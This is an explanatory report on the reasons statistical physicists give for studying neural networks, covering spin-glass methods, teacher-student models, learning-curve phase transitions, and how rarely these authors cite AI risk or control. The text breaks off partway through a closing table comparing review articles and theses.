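# The reasons statistical physicists give for studying machine learning

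## What the research program is and how to read its reasons

The statistical physics of learning is a branch of theoretical physics that studies how neural networks learn from examples. Its methods come from the theory of disordered matter, especially spin glasses, which are magnetic alloys, such as copper with a little manganese, whose atoms interact in an irregular pattern. The program took shape in the 1980s. John Hopfield published a neural-network model of memory in 1982, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 how much it could store, and Elizabeth Gardner then applied the same methods to networks that learn a task from examples. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo, Cirac and colleagues, 2019), a review for physicists, places the peak of this work in the early 1990s and concedes that it had little influence on machine-learning practitioners.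 Interest revived after about 2010, when deep networks (networks with many layers) began to win pattern-recognition contests and existing theory could not explain their success.

Many of these physicists have explained in print why the work is worth doing. This report covers which reasons they give, whether the risks and control of AI systems are among them, and whether the program's results support the reasons given. These topics require some knowledge of what the program does.

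### Weights as particles, data as disorder

A lump of metal contains too many atoms to follow individually, so statistical physicists calculate averages over the possible arrangements. At low temperature, the system favors arrangements with low energy. In an ordinary magnet, all neighboring atoms tend to line up. In a spin glass, some pairs tend to line up and others to point in opposite directions, in a random pattern that stays fixed while the atoms flip. Physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder. Nobody could write down the pattern for a real sample, so theorists draw it from a probability distribution and look for properties that are the same for almost every draw. They call these properties self-averaging, and this is why two pieces of the same alloy give the same reading in the laboratory.

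Marc Mézard, one of the physicists who developed the theory of spin glasses, sets out the translation to machine learning in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023). A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units, its weights, determine the output. The weights take the place of the atoms. The loss, a number that measures the network's errors on its training examples, takes the place of the energy. The examples stay fixed while the weights change, so they act as the quenched disorder. Each possible setting *W* of the weights then has a probability

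*P*(*W*) ∝ *P*₀(*W*) · exp(−*β* · *L*(*W*))

where *L* is the loss, *P*₀ expresses any preference among weights before the data arrive (for small ones, say), and *β* is an inverse temperature. When *β* is large, nearly all the probability sits on the weights with the smallest loss. Training a network thus amounts to finding the lowest-energy state of a disordered system.

The translation is useful because physicists can describe such systems with very few numbers, which they call order parameters. For an ordinary magnet, they need only the magnetization, which is the average direction of its atoms. In a spin glass the magnetization averages out to zero, so theorists instead use an overlap, which measures how alike the arrangements are in two copies of the same sample. They can compare two settings of a network's weights in the same way, and if they can calculate a handful of overlaps, they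 can find the error on new data without knowing the individual weights. Mézard sees it as one of the big open questions whether a small set of order parameters will be enough for modern deep networks.

### The teacher-student model

To calculate a network's error, one has to know the right answers, and nobody has a formula that gives them for photographs of cats and dogs. In the teacher-student model, the theorist instead makes up the rule by choosing the weights of one network, the teacher, at random. The teacher labels a set of random inputs, and a second network, the student, has to recover the rule from these examples without seeing the teacher's weights. Because the theorist knows the rule, they can calculate the student's error exactly. If both are single-layer networks that answer yes or no, and the inputs favor no direction, they disagree on a fraction *θ*/π of new inputs, where *θ*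 is the angle between their weight vectors. The error then depends only on the cosine of *θ*, called the overlap.

Besides the hidden rule, the model needs a ratio of examples to parameters, *α* = *n*/*p*. The number of examples means little by itself, because a thousand examples are plenty for ten parameters and almost nothing for a million. Theorists let *n* and *p* grow without limit while holding *α* fixed. In that limit the error is self-averaging, which means that one curve of error against *α* describes almost every random draw of the data. A learning problem whose error theorists can calculate exactly in this way is called a solvable model, though the calculation is often long.

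This is typical-case analysis. When the program began, most learning theorists in computer science instead sought bounds on the error that hold for any distribution of the data, however unfavorable. These bounds apply more widely but predict less about typical behavior. Carleo and colleagues point to calculations from around 1990 in which learning passes abruptly from poor to good generalization (performance on data outside the training set) as examples accumulate, behavior that the worst-case bounds do not reveal. The bounds are even less informative for deep networks, which often have far more weights than training examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers trained state-of-the-art image classifiers on randomly generated labels, and the networks fitted them perfectly. A theory that considers only how much a network can fit therefore cannot explain why the same network generalizes well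 when the labels are true.

Physicists use artificial data so that they can solve their models exactly. In the traditional models the inputs are pure noise, without the structure found in images or text. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* gives the example of a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which each image has hundreds of pixels but the images vary in only about 15 independent ways. Anyone who cites a result from a solvable model as a reason to trust a real system has to argue that the result also holds for structured data.

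In Europe, the work is concentrated in a few cities. Paris has the École Normale Supérieure, and nearby Saclay has the Institut de physique théorique. In Rome, Giorgio Parisi solved the standard model of a spin glass, which earned him a share of the 2021 Nobel Prize in physics. Milan has a group at Bocconi University, Trieste has two international institutes, SISSA and ICTP, and in Lausanne Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová lead groups at the technical university EPFL. People move among these places. Zdeborová supervised the Saclay doctoral thesis of Aubin (2020), *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, Mézard examined it for the École Normale Supérieure, and Krzakala attended the defense as a guest from Lausanne. Because these researchers are so closely connected, several texts that give the same reason may represent fewer independent opinions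 than they seem to.

### Six kinds of reason

Physicists give six kinds of reasons for this work. The sample sentences in the table are invented, and they fit these kinds more neatly than real sentences do.

| Kind of reason | What the author wants | Invented sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining generalization | To know why trained networks do well on new data | "We study this model because nobody can explain why a network with more weights than examples predicts so well." |
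| Reliability | To know when to trust an answer and how large the error may be | "Hospitals need to know how often a classifier will fail, and our theory is a step toward telling them." |
| Interpretability | To be able to say, in terms a person can follow, how a network reaches its output | "We need a theory so that a judge can learn why the program refused bail." |
| Scientific curiosity | To understand an interesting object for its own sake | "Learning machines are a new kind of complex matter, and that is reason enough for a physicist to study them." |
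| Practical or energy gains | To build systems that are better, cheaper or less wasteful | "A theory of training would replace trial and error and save a great deal of electricity." |
| Risk, control and alignment | To prevent serious harm, to keep people able to direct or stop AI systems, or to make the systems pursue what people intend | "We must understand these systems because we may otherwise lose the ability to stop them." |

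A single sentence often gives more than one kind of reason. Mézard ends his article by arguing that only a solid theory can turn a network's output from a black-box guess into a statement that people can explain and justify, and "whose worst-case behaviour can be controlled". That gives two reasons, interpretability and reliability. It does not give the last reason in the table, because Mézard uses "controlled" in the mathematical sense of keeping an error within known limits. The word "risk" can be just as misleading. Machine-learning researchers call the average loss on the training examples the "empirical risk", so a word search through this literature finds many uses of "risk" that have nothing to do with danger.

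A sentence counts as a stated reason if the writer offers it as grounds for doing the research and it is specific enough to fit one of the six kinds. The usual signs are "because", "in order to", or a claim that some problem calls for a theory. Anything mentioned only as background, an example or a caveat is a passing mention. For example, a physicist might open an article with "Neural networks now drive cars and translate speeches, and governments are worried about them", then calculate how many patterns a network can store. The governments' worry is a passing mention here. It would be a stated reason if the physicist had written "Governments cannot regulate machines whose behavior nobody can predict, and this is why we need a theory".

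Some cases are close. In the foreword to his thesis, Aubin writes that the lack of theory raises questions about deep networks' efficiency and "potential risks in many areas". His next sentence begins "As a result" and calls for theoretical foundations built on simple models. Under the rule, risk is a passing mention here, because Aubin names no harm and nobody who would suffer it, and he bases his call for theory on the missing explanation of how training works. But "As a result" does link the call to risk, so risk would count as a reason under a looser rule, and readers who prefer one can add such cases back.

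### What each kind of text can show

A stated reason is evidence of what an author chose to print for a particular audience. In a review's introduction, much of that choice is convention. Carleo and colleagues begin theirs with self-driving cars, health care, finance, manufacturing and energy, as many articles on machine learning do, so the list is weak evidence of why any of the eight authors took up the subject. Lecture notes address students who have already chosen the course. An essay by one person, such as Zdeborová's 2020 call for physicists to study deep learning, comes closest to a personal account, though its purpose is to persuade.

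Mission statements are written partly for funders. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) examine "social claims", the passages in which machine-learning researchers describe the benefits their work may bring. They argue that these claims help researchers obtain money and influence, and that no mechanism holds anyone to account when the benefits fail to appear. They extend the criticism to purely theoretical work, which they think often makes social claims implicitly. If they are right, a reason given in a mission statement is good evidence of what an institute's leaders expect funders to value, but weak evidence of what its members work on.

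A signature on an open letter shows that the person was willing to support its concern publicly, but not that the concern guides their research. Signers endorse words that others may have written, and they may care about one paragraph while merely tolerating the rest.

Remarks about harm in recent conference papers are harder to interpret because the organizers ask about it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, at first required a separate section on a paper's broader impact. The chairs then replaced it with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, as Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2022) recount in *AI Ethics Statements*. The current guidelines add that many papers will be foundational research without ties to particular applications. Authors can answer in a line. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) states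 a belief that the work has no direct societal impacts. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which is much closer in subject to the physicists' work, says that it discusses scientific and practical benefits but no harms, since its method is itself a tool for understanding neural networks. So a paper like these may mention harm only because the conference asked, and may leave it out because the form allows that.

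One can report that a text doesn't give a reason only after reading all of it. Even then, the omission doesn't show that the reason is unimportant to the author, who may worry about AI every day but consider a physics journal the wrong place to mention it.

### A baseline from machine learning

A physicist's silence about harm would be striking if other machine learning researchers routinely discussed it. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, measured whether they did. They took the 100 most-cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They also rated every paper on two four-step scales, one for how well it connected the project to a need of society and one for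 how far it discussed possible harm. A second annotator also rated 40 percent of the papers, and agreement on the two scales was substantial (weighted kappa of 0.60 and 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement).

Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without justifying the connection, 11 justified it somewhat, and 4 did so rigorously. Possible harm was not mentioned in 98 papers, mentioned in one and discussed in one. Claims of real-world usefulness appeared mostly in the introduction and rarely came up again.

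Birhane and colleagues count better theoretical understanding of multi-layer networks as a need of the research community, so a physicist's paper justified only by the wish to explain generalization would be among the 68. They deliberately chose famous papers because these reflect and shape the field's values, which means the percentages do not describe an average paper. The percentages are also dated, since the latest papers in the sample are from 2019, before NeurIPS began asking about broader impact.

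Newer studies cover far more papers and read them less closely. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) covers 101,919 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024. A language model extracted each paper's main research question from the title and abstract, and a classifier, trained on about 1,000 sentences that people had labeled, judged whether the question concerned society. It did in 12 percent of all the papers and in 8 percent of those by teams of computer scientists alone. The study found no clear trend over the decade in how societal the papers were. Its distinction between a central societal question and a peripheral remark resembles the one between a stated reason and a passing mention. But the 12 percent is not comparable to the 32 papers in which Birhane's team found at least some societal need, because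 a paper can name such a need without making it the research question. The sample also excludes arXiv's machine-learning and physics categories, where most of the physicists' work appears.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended Birhane's approach in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They defined ten research values, among them societal implications and the understanding of phenomena, and used word lists to detect them in 226,600 computer-science abstracts from 2013 to 2022. In fields close to AI, seven of the ten became more frequent. They warn against drawing conclusions about full papers from abstracts. The warning is justified, because Birhane's team had found that remarks on real-world use cluster in introductions. Birhane's team had also tested automatic labeling and found that it missed subtly expressed values.

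Neither newer study updates the 98 percent figure. Jiang and colleagues do not report what share of abstracts mention harm, and Markus and colleagues use a measure that does not distinguish papers on detecting disease in medical images from papers on the dangers of AI.

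## Reviews and textbooks from 1992 to 2001

In *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997), the physicist Wolfgang Kinzel describes three objectives of neural network research. Neurobiologists want to understand how learning, memory and recognition arise from the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. Computer scientists want algorithms that learn from examples, and hope to solve problems too hard for the rule-based methods of artificial intelligence. Physicists regard neural networks as complex systems, whose large-scale properties emerge from a huge number of interacting units, and want to describe them with mathematical relations, scaling laws and phase transitions.

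This describes three disciplines, and only part of it explains why Kinzel himself does the work. He expects the statistical physics of neural networks to survive the next century "in view of the big challenge to understand the brain". He also believes that only the methods of physics can calculate the abrupt changes in very large networks. Of the six kinds of reason, understanding the brain comes closest to scientific curiosity, and better algorithms are a practical gain.

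### Brains, algorithms and physics

Other physicists of the time also gave the brain as their reason. Horner and Kühn open their 1997 review, *Neural Networks*, by calling the understanding of our own brain an extraordinary scientific challenge, and they put questions of biological relevance ahead of those that matter to machine learning. The difficulty is that the physicists' model neurons are crude. Each one adds up its inputs and is either on or off. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (2001), the field's standard textbook, Engel and Van den Broeck concede that for every objection to this model it is easy to find another. They reply that the collective behavior of magnets, liquid crystals and superfluids often hardly depends on microscopic details, and they make it a central hypothesis of the field that learning from examples is collective behavior of this sort. Kinzel defends the simplification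 in the same way, arguing that nobody can write down the full quantum mechanics of a piece of iron, but physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from a model in which each atom points up or down.

One result fits this objective well. In a Hopfield network every neuron connects to every other, and the network can restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that a very large network does this well if it stores fewer than about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. Above that number, recall fails completely. Like human memory, the network can retrieve the whole from a fragment. But Kinzel compares none of his calculations with recordings from a real brain, and he says it is unclear whether mathematical language can describe the brain at all.

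Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, combine the biological and computer-science objectives, arguing that understanding generalization matters for designing machine-learning strategies and gives insight into how living things learn. Opper and Kinzel (1996), in *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization*, ask how far solvable mathematical models can explain learning from examples. Both texts give explaining generalization as a reason for studying machine learning, which is the clearest link between the work of the 1990s and the program today.

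Watkin, Rau and Biehl (1993) wrote *The statistical mechanics of learning a rule* for physicists in general and justified the subject by its value to physics. In the abstract they describe learning theory as "a workshop in which to develop new, exact analytical techniques", and they expect the new tools to help conventional physics. Learning a rule from examples resembles the inverse problems that physicists often meet, in which they work back from measurements to the cause. On this view, neural networks are useful to physics even if physics doesn't help engineers. In the abstract and preface of *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Urbanczik (2002) promises a concise introduction to the formal methods but doesn't say what they are for.

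These authors were also closely connected. Michael Biehl, who co-wrote the 1993 review, commented on both Kinzel's and Urbanczik's manuscripts, and Urbanczik did part of his research in Kinzel's group.

### A learning curve and a sudden jump

Engel and Van den Broeck introduce the subject with a small experiment. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Theirs has 20 inputs, the digits of two 10-digit binary numbers, and its task is to determine whether the first number is larger. A programmer could set the weights directly by giving each digit its place value, positive for the first number and negative for the second. Engel and Van den Broeck instead start with random weights, pick some of the roughly one million possible inputs at random, and adjust the weights after each wrong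 output until the perceptron classifies all of these training examples correctly. They then measure its error on every possible input.

Plotting this error against the number of training examples gives a learning curve. The error starts at 50 percent, the rate for pure guessing, and is already low after a few hundred examples, a tiny fraction of all the inputs. It falls quickly at first because the perceptron answers 15 out of 16 inputs correctly once the weights for the first three digits of each number are right. The last digits matter only when all the earlier ones agree, so few examples reveal their weights, and the error falls slowly at the end. Engel and Van den Broeck averaged the curve over 1,000 random training sets and compared it with two curves calculated from statistical mechanics, one exact and one approximate. Much of their book teaches readers to calculate such curves.

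When the weights can take any value, the learning curve is smooth. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, showed that if the training error also varies smoothly with the weights, the error on new data eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. They also found that the curve can be discontinuous if the weights are limited to discrete values. Kinzel works through the simplest case, in which every teacher and student weight is either +1 or −1.

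Training in this model is noisy, which means that the student sometimes accepts a change that makes its answers worse. A temperature *T* sets the amount of noise. Kinzel takes the case of high temperature, in which each example has little influence and the student needs a great many of them. The error on the examples is then practically the same as the error on new data, and a single number describes the student, its overlap *R* with the teacher. *R* is 1 if all the weights agree and 0 if half of them do. The student settles at the value of *R* that gives the lowest free energy

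*f*(*R*) = *α* · arccos(*R*)/π − *T* · *S*(*R*)

where *α* is the number of examples per weight and arccos(*R*)/π is the error. The entropy *S*(*R*) measures how many settings of the weights have the overlap *R*:

*S*(*R*) = ln 2 − ½[(1+*R*) ln(1+*R*) + (1−*R*) ln(1−*R*)]

The error term of the free energy favors the teacher's own weights. The entropy term favors a partial match, because an enormous number of settings match the teacher partly and only one matches it completely. With few examples, the entropy term dominates and the student's performance remains mediocre. As *α*/*T* passes 1.69, the lowest point of the free energy moves abruptly to *R* = 1, where the student has every weight of the teacher, and the error given by the formula drops from about 30 percent to zero.

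Between 1.69 and 2.08, the mediocre state is still a local minimum, and a student can get stuck in this metastable state, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Above 2.08 the state disappears. The critical value of 1.69 is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature, so at *T* = 10 the jump comes at about 17 examples per weight. This value holds only for high temperatures, but Kinzel reports that a longer calculation finds the same kind of jump when training has no noise.

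A more disturbing example from Kinzel is the parity machine, in which several perceptrons each receive their own part of the input and the output is the product of their answers. For a long stretch of training, the student reproduces all of its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new inputs. At a critical number of examples it suddenly begins to generalize, and its error then falls at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of perceptrons. The standard worst-case measure of complexity does increase with that number, so it misrepresents how this machine learns.

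Strictly, such jumps exist only in infinitely large networks. Kinzel shows a simulation of a related problem, finding the direction that separates two clouds of data points. In it, the transition is still smooth at 1,000 dimensions.

### Why practitioners took little notice

Kinzel ends his talk by claiming that theoretical physics has had an impact on neurobiology and computer science, but he gives no example of a biologist or engineer who used a physicist's result. In 2019, Carleo and colleagues judged that the influence on machine learning had been much smaller, mainly because practitioners and theorists in that field were focused on worst-case bounds. Such bounds often rest on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of data points that a type of network can label in every possible way. The physicists' exact curves were for random inputs and a known teacher, so they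 were of little use to an engineer who wanted to classify photographs or forecast prices and had neither. Other models were needed to answer questions that arose in practice, such as why networks with very many weights don't overfit, which the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995.

Carleo and colleagues add two reasons in discussing early physics papers on finding hidden structure in data, including the work on two clouds that Kinzel presents. These papers lacked mathematical rigor, and physicists had a limited understanding of which problems an algorithm could solve in a reasonable time. Both criticisms also apply to the perceptron calculations.

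The problem of rigor comes from the replica method, the physicists' main tool. To describe a typical training set, they need the average of a logarithm, because a few unusual training sets can outweigh all the others in a plain average. The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate directly, so physicists imagine *n* identical copies of the system, find a formula that holds when *n* is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then let *n* shrink to zero. Urbanczik acknowledges that this last step rests on an assumption. The method still gives the right answer in cases that mathematicians can check. Gardner used it to calculate that a large perceptron can memorize random labels for up to two examples per weight, which agrees exactly with a counting formula that the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli found in 1852. But a computer scientist who wanted a proof would not have accepted the method because of such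 agreement.

The calculations replace the training process with a sum over all possible settings of the weights. This shows where training ends up if it has unlimited time. It doesn't show whether a practical algorithm gets there, and a student stuck in the metastable state may not.

Some learning theorists paid attention to the physicists' work. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby presented their results at the computer scientists' conference on learning theory in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1991). Haussler, Opper and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, called the physicists' theory "popular" and placed it in a common framework with the VC approach. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues) uses the physicists' ideas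 to prove bounds that are often much tighter than the VC bounds. It credits statistical physics with the most striking evidence that VC bounds can miss the true shape of a learning curve. A Physics Today review of Engel and Van den Broeck's textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* says that the methods of statistical mechanics have had "a significant impact" on learning theory.

These judgments come partly from insiders. Manfred Opper, a physicist, co-wrote the paper that calls the theory popular, Seung and Tishby co-wrote the paper on rigorous bounds, and *Physics Today* is a magazine for physicists. But Tishby also co-wrote the 2019 review, so the verdict of minor influence comes from an insider too, and he had no obvious motive to understate his own field's success. The evidence fits a program that some computer science theorists knew and respected but that people who built neural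 networks could largely ignore.

### Harm, control and the machines of the time

Kinzel's talk mentions neither harm from neural networks nor the need to control them. The abstracts of the 1992 article and the 1993 review don't either, although abstracts of physics papers rarely have room for these subjects. In their opening pages, Engel and Van den Broeck warn readers about hype instead. They recall that the perceptron set off a first period of euphoria in the 1960s and that many people greatly overestimated its relevance, until a clear statement of its limits ended the excitement in 1969. Kinzel likewise says that practical research has replaced the "exaggerated promises" of the 1980s.

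Physicists had little reason to be alarmed by the machines of this period. Engel and Van den Broeck illustrate learning from examples with a network of logic gates that learned to add numbers and a multilayer network that learned to read English text aloud. Kinzel says that people already used neural networks for many problems in engineering, science and the economy, so mistakes could have had real consequences. But according to Carleo and colleagues, inputs then had hundreds of components, while later systems handle millions. Even the famous machine-learning papers of 2008 to 2019 almost never discussed harm, and the physicists of the 1990s were writing about far weaker systems.

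One result in Kinzel's talk bears on reliability. A teacher's labels are sometimes wrong, and the student has to estimate how often. If its estimate is far enough below the true rate, the student learns nothing about the rule, however many examples it sees. This would be a reason for caution for anyone relying on such a system, but Kinzel presents it as another example of a sudden change in a network's behavior.

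## Review articles and lecture notes since 2016

In the 1990s, physicists said they studied neural networks to understand the brain, find better algorithms and contribute to physics. Deep learning gave them another reason: its success has far outpaced the understanding of how large networks learn and generalize. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) begins with this reason. Huang works in Tokyo and Deng in Hefei and Shanghai, so researchers outside the program's European centers give it too.

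Six texts written between 2019 and 2026 give other reasons alongside it. Two are reviews, one by Huang and Deng and one by Carleo and colleagues. Mézard's *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* is an overview for physicists, and Böttcher and Wheeler's *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) introduces newcomers to the subject. The other two are doctoral theses. Aubin wrote his in Saclay, and Ariosto's *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes his research in Como.

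The comparison leaves out several texts that specialists would expect to see: Lenka Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala's 2016 review of statistical inference and their lecture notes for EPFL; the 2020 reviews by Yasaman Bahri and co-authors and by Marylou Gabrié; Gabrié's 2023 survey with Surya Ganguli, Carlo Lucibello and Riccardo Zecchina; Hugo Cui's 2024 review of narrow networks; and the lectures from the 2022 Les Houches summer school. The comparison therefore supports no claim about the reasons those texts give or omit. Several of these texts are central to the research program, so a pattern among the six texts compared may not hold for the literature as a whole.

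### Explaining why deep networks work

In their pages on statistical physics, Carleo and colleagues say they draw on physics "to provide better understanding of problems in machine learning". One such problem is the choice of training method. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and stochastic gradient descent saves time by calculating each step from only a few examples. Engineers use many variants and choose among them by rules of thumb. Carleo and colleagues would like more theoretical insight into this choice, so their reason is partly practical.

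Two of the three gaps Aubin describes in the theory concern training and generalization. The loss of a deep network forms a complicated landscape with many valleys, and a training method that only goes downhill should get stuck in a poor one. In practice it usually ends in a valley where the network also does well on new data. Networks with more weights than examples should also overfit, fitting the accidents of the training set and failing on new data. Yet as networks grow, the error on new data often keeps falling at the point where, as Mézard puts it, it should shoot up.

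The remaining gap concerns design. Around 1990, mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any smooth function if the layer is wide enough. The theorem doesn't establish how wide the layer must be, how many examples the network needs or how to train it. Aubin adds the practical argument that engineers, lacking theoretical guarantees, rely on oversized networks and large datasets, and that their results may fall short of what is possible. A baby can recognize cats and dogs after seeing a few pictures, while the best models of his day needed millions.

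Böttcher and Wheeler put the practical reason first. Half of their chapter is about measuring and visualizing the loss landscapes of deep networks. They expect these visualizations to help people design better training methods and networks that generalize better.

These reviews and lecture notes rarely give the brain as a reason for studying machine learning, though Kinzel and others gave it as a main reason in the 1990s. Aubin remarks that deep learning has moved far away from neuroscience. Mézard notes in passing that a deep network analyzes an image from small features to large ones, as successive visual areas do in primate brains. Huang and Deng refer readers to another review for the comparison with biological neurons, and mention neuroscience only at the end, as a field whose ideas might help. Böttcher and Wheeler say that neuroscience and artificial networks have influenced each other,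 but they present this as history.

### A subject for physics

Mézard also sees deep networks as a challenge to physics itself, and says in his abstract that analyzing them requires a new chapter of spin glass theory. The existing theory mostly assumes independent disorder, in which knowing how one pair of atoms interacts doesn't help predict how the next pair does. Real data don't fit this assumption. The small photographs in a set often used to test image classifiers vary in only about 35 independent ways, and handwritten digits also vary in only a few. Words in a text can depend on words many pages earlier. Mézard's example is a sentence from his own article that breaks off before the word "loss". To guess the word, a reader has to remember the much earlier passage where he defined the loss. Images and texts also have parts within parts. A photograph of a lecture hall shows students, each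 student has a head, and each head has eyes.

Physicists have begun to build such structure into artificial data. In the hidden manifold model, which Mézard helped to develop, each component of an input is

*ξ*ᵢ = *g*( *F*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *F*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + … + *F*ᵢ_D *s*_D )

where *s*₁ to *s*_D are a few random numbers, the coefficients *F* are fixed, and *g* is a nonlinear function. An input may have a thousand components *ξ*ᵢ, but it varies in only *D* independent ways, as real images do. If the coefficients are well balanced, the signals that reach the hidden layer follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the traditional methods of spin glass theory work again. Mézard points out the drawback. The same result shows that the model is equivalent to one with Gaussian inputs of some kind, so it can't contain everything that makes real images different from noise. He calls the first models with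 parts within parts "still rather rudimentary".

In the conclusion of his article, he calls this work "a fascinating new challenge", which expresses scientific curiosity, though he also gives practical reasons. Huang and Deng show similar curiosity in asking whether deep learning has universality principles. In physics, universality means that very different materials follow the same laws near a phase transition, because most microscopic details stop mattering there. If neural networks had something similar, one theory could cover many architectures. Huang and Deng call the question one of the most ambitious in the field and don't claim that anyone has answered it.

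Aubin writes that physicists were frustrated by the neglect of their early work, and that mathematical physicists later began to prove the old results rigorously to win more influence. His thesis is part of that effort. He and his co-authors proved formulas, in one case under a technical assumption, for several models that earlier physicists had solved only with the replica method.

The newer work also takes computing time into account, which the calculations of the 1990s ignored. For example, when Kinzel's student network, whose weights can only be +1 or −1, is trained without noise, its error drops to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. Mézard reports that an efficient algorithm, which passes estimates back and forth between examples and weights, can find the teacher's weights above about 1.5. Between these two values, the examples determine the rule but the algorithm doesn't find it.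 Aubin and his co-authors found a similar gap in a network with two layers, and take it as a strong sign that no efficient algorithm exists in the gap.

### Trust and accidents

Ariosto gives the clearest reason from safety. Deep networks identify pedestrians and traffic signs for self-driving cars, look for cancer in mammograms and flag fraudulent payments, and he thinks they may soon assist or replace people in various decisions. He observes that we tend to use them as black boxes, and asks whether readers would trust an algorithm to drive their car if they didn't understand how it worked. They might not know whether it was fair, predictable or able to resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a network. For example, a car could crash because its software mistakes an unusual pattern in the asphalt for another car. He writes that a deep understanding of how these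 algorithms work can reduce this risk.

This counts as a stated reason because Ariosto names a harm and offers the research as a way to prevent it. It falls under AI risk, since people could die when such a system fails, but his introduction doesn't discuss misuse or the possibility of people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system. He mentions that machines in decision-making roles raise ethical problems, but sets these aside as outside the scope of a physics thesis.

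Ariosto's research addresses only part of the danger he describes. In one chapter he derives a bound on a deep network's error on new data. The bound depends on the size of the network's last layer, not on its total number of weights, and improves on earlier worst-case bounds by several orders of magnitude. It is useful for judging how often a network will be wrong, but a low average error still allows rare mistakes, such as the crash in his example. He says that understanding how networks form internal representations of their data would reduce the risk. He studies this in another chapter, using a simple, controlled dataset, and describes the work as preliminary.

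Mézard's argument from reliability has a similar weakness. He wants theory to control a network's worst-case behavior, but he recommends typical-case analysis. In the same article he faults computer scientists' worst-case bounds for being far from the typical behavior seen in experiments. A theory that describes typical behavior well may give little information about the worst case, so his method doesn't obviously lead to the result he promises.

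Aubin's thesis contains one bridge between the two. Computer scientists often base their bounds on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of a given type can fit labels chosen by coin tosses. If the best network of that type still gets a fraction *ε* of the random labels wrong, then for yes-or-no outputs the complexity is

*R* = 1 − 2*ε*

Physicists can calculate *ε* as the lowest energy of a disordered system. Gardner showed that for a large perceptron, *ε* is 0 below two examples per weight, so *R* has its highest value, 1. The bound on the error then guarantees nothing, although a perceptron that learns from a teacher already does better than chance. Physicists can therefore calculate when a worst-case guarantee is empty. Even a good guarantee of this type limits only the average error on new inputs like those in the training set, so a car maker can't use it to predict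 what the network will do with a strange patch of asphalt.

Mézard explains that handwritten digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, then suggests in parentheses that engineers should train networks to detect inputs far from anything in their training data and give no answer for them. This is sensible safety advice, but he mentions it only in passing and doesn't use it as an argument for the theory.

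Aubin mentions potential risks in passing in his foreword. He is slightly more specific in the French version, where he refers to areas of application, but he doesn't name a harm in either version.

Carleo and colleagues mention danger in their introduction only to illustrate what machine learning does, using the example of a self-driving car that has learned to recognize it. They also call machine-learning models notoriously opaque, to explain why some physicists are suspicious of machine learning as a tool for physics. They don't offer this opacity as a reason to study neural networks with the methods of physics.

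Many other words that suggest safety have technical meanings in these texts, as "empirical risk" does for Aubin, Carleo and colleagues, and Huang and Deng. Mézard uses "alignment" for spins that point the same way, while Huang and Deng use it for training noise that is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Huang and Deng's "control parameters" are quantities that a physicist varies to change the state of a system, such as temperature. Böttcher and Wheeler mention control theory, a branch of engineering, as a neighboring field.

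Huang and Deng use "robust" in a technical sense that is easily confused with the ordinary one. Their "robust ensembles" are dense groups of good solutions. If a network's weights lie in such a group, small changes to them do little harm. The attacks that worry Ariosto change the input and leave the weights alone, so a network could be robust in Huang and Deng's sense and still be vulnerable to them. Huang and Deng don't discuss such attacks, AI safety, or whether people should trust AI systems. They call one mathematical tool "diagnostic and interpretive", but it helps theorists understand training and doesn't explain a particular answer to the person affected by it.

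The table lists the six texts by date. The last column shows how much of each text its entry covers, and "none" applies only to the parts covered.

| Text | Year | Where the authors work | Main reason | Reason from safety | Part covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleo and colleagues | 2019 | United States, Canada, Germany, France, Israel, South Africa | Better understanding of problems in machine learning | None; danger and opacity are passing mentions | Introduction |
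| Aubin | 2020 | Saclay, France | Explaining why deep networks train and generalize well | Passing mention of "potential risks" | Foreword and parts of the first three chapters |
| *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* | 2023 | Milan, Italy | Predictions that people can explain and justify; a new problem for physics | Reliability, without mention of harm | Whole text |
| Böttcher and Wheeler | 2024 | Frankfurt, Germany | Better training methods and better generalization | None | Abstract and opening sections |
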